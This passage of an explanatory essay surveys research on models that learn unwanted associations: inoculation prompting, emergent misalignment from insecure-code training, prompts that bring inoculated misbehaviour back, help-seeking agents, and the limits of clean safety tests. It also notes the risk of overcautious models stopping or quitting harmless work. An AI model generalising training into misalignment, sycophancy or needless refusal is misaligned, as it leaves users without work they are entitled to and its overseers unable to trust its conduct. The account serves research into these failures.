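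Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading cues are. Let s be the share of questions that contain one. For Qwen, the synthetic images add 43.2 points on those questions and cost 14.0 on the rest, so overall accuracy improves only if

43.2 × s > 14.0 × (1 − s), or s > 24%

For Llama the figure is 30%, and mixing in ordinary images lowers both figures, to about 19% and 23%. In the original benchmarks, the researchers attributed 194 of GPT-4o's errors to misleading cues, about 0.3% of the 55,911 questions. This count leaves out misleading cues that didn't cause an error, but the true share would have to be many times higher for the fine-tuning to be worthwhile. It could still be worthwhile if errors on the misleading cases were much more harmful than others.

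Changing the prompt took less work but also helped less. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen to describe possible misleading features before it answered, its accuracy on the 124 original images rose from 37.9% to 51.6%, and it did no worse on ordinary images. Standard step-by-step reasoning did not change its accuracy on the original images.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour, but leaves the flawed answers as they are. After training, developers use the model without that request.

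Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the instruction was added to the Spanish half, it reliably used French.

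Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction works by making the training answer less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. Suppose the model would give a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The training penalty for the Spanish, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, would be 4.6 without the instruction and only 0.05 with it, so nearly all of the pressure to speak Spanish in general would disappear.

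Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the prompt. The models still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. A second prompt, which described a model whose code often has a subtle error, also reduced the misalignment. A closely matched prompt without the mention of errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. This fits the earlier finding that training on insecure code causes little misalignment when the user in the training data asks for the code for a class.

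In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a planted false correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 0 to 2. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. With the best wording, stating the link between ambiance and high scores in the training prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy. Naming the wrong feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

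The main drawback is that developers must know about the unwanted link in advance. The wording of the prompt also matters, and its effects are hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Before training, developers can screen wordings by how strongly they bring out the unwanted behaviour. This strength had a correlation of 0.90 with success in the restaurant test and 0.57 to 0.69 in three others. But some models won't follow a request to misbehave. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit harmful advice often failed, possibly for this reason.

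A more serious problem is that prompts can still elicit the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that marks the bad examples with an invented word for a quarantined environment. With an ordinary prompt, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on tasks like those in training and 0.17 on others. Including the invented word in the prompt raised the scores to 0.51 and 0.37, and the ordinary word "simulation" raised them to 0.43 and 0.33. In many cases, a prompt stating that the invented word did not apply also raised the scores.

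Inoculation can replace one learned association with another, cued by the training prompt, which the model can also over-apply. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the inoculated behaviour returned more often when a prompt produced internal activity similar to that produced by the training prompts. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. A developer who checks only for prompts that resemble the inoculation text could therefore miss others that bring the behaviour back.

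### Asking for help or stopping

Plaut proposes training systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe. One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because heading for the wall and heading for the coin had both fitted its training.

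Plaut's team let the agent hand over control to a mentor who knew the real goal, and compared rules for when to do so. Two simple rules did best: asking for help when the agent's preferred action had a low probability, and asking at random moments, which catches an agent that has been stuck for a long time. Several more complex methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over randomly chosen levels. Plaut notes that asking at random moments works here only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the help would come too late.

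For language models, the evidence comes from prompting rather than training. In one trial, 12 models attempted 144 simulated tasks that involved tools, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Telling the models that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Telling them exactly when to quit, for example when they could not rule out harm, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

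That is a small drawback, but the comparison had no prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit. The tasks also came from a single benchmark built around possible risks. Ordinary work would give a cautious model more opportunities to stop for no reason, and a model that already misclassifies harmless text as threatening might stop often.

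To be cautious, a model must also recognise that something is wrong. Anthropic's research model always abandoned its broken task once the instructions allowed it to, but the task's target was missing, which is easy to notice. A misleading cue makes an unfamiliar case look familiar, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, stronger associations led to fewer refusals. Plaut's team proved that an agent can eventually do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. But they assumed that the agent can measure exactly how similar each situation is to those it has seen before.

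### What a clean test can promise

Whatever remedy developers choose, they will want to test the model before releasing it. Suppose they run 300 independent trials and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Over a million requests, a 1% rate would produce about 10,000 errors. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without an error.

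Even this limit assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten versions each of 30 questions, and all versions of a question succeed or fail together, the developers have effectively run only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. The limit also assumes that they notice every error. If their grading misses half of the errors, the limit doubles.

Above all, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a cue appears in one request in 1,000 and always causes an error. A random sample of 300 requests has a 74% chance of not including the cue, but the model will make about 1,000 errors in a million requests. If a new group of customers uses the cue in one request in ten, the model will make about 100,000 errors in a million of their requests. Running more test prompts will not reveal the problem if none of them contain the cue.

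Developers can learn much more about a cue they already suspect. If they run 300 varied prompts that all contain it and find no errors, the error rate on such prompts is probably below 1%. If the cue appears in one request in 1,000, it would then probably cause at most about ten errors per million requests. But developers would need a separate test for each cue, and nobody has a complete list of the cues that a large model has learned.
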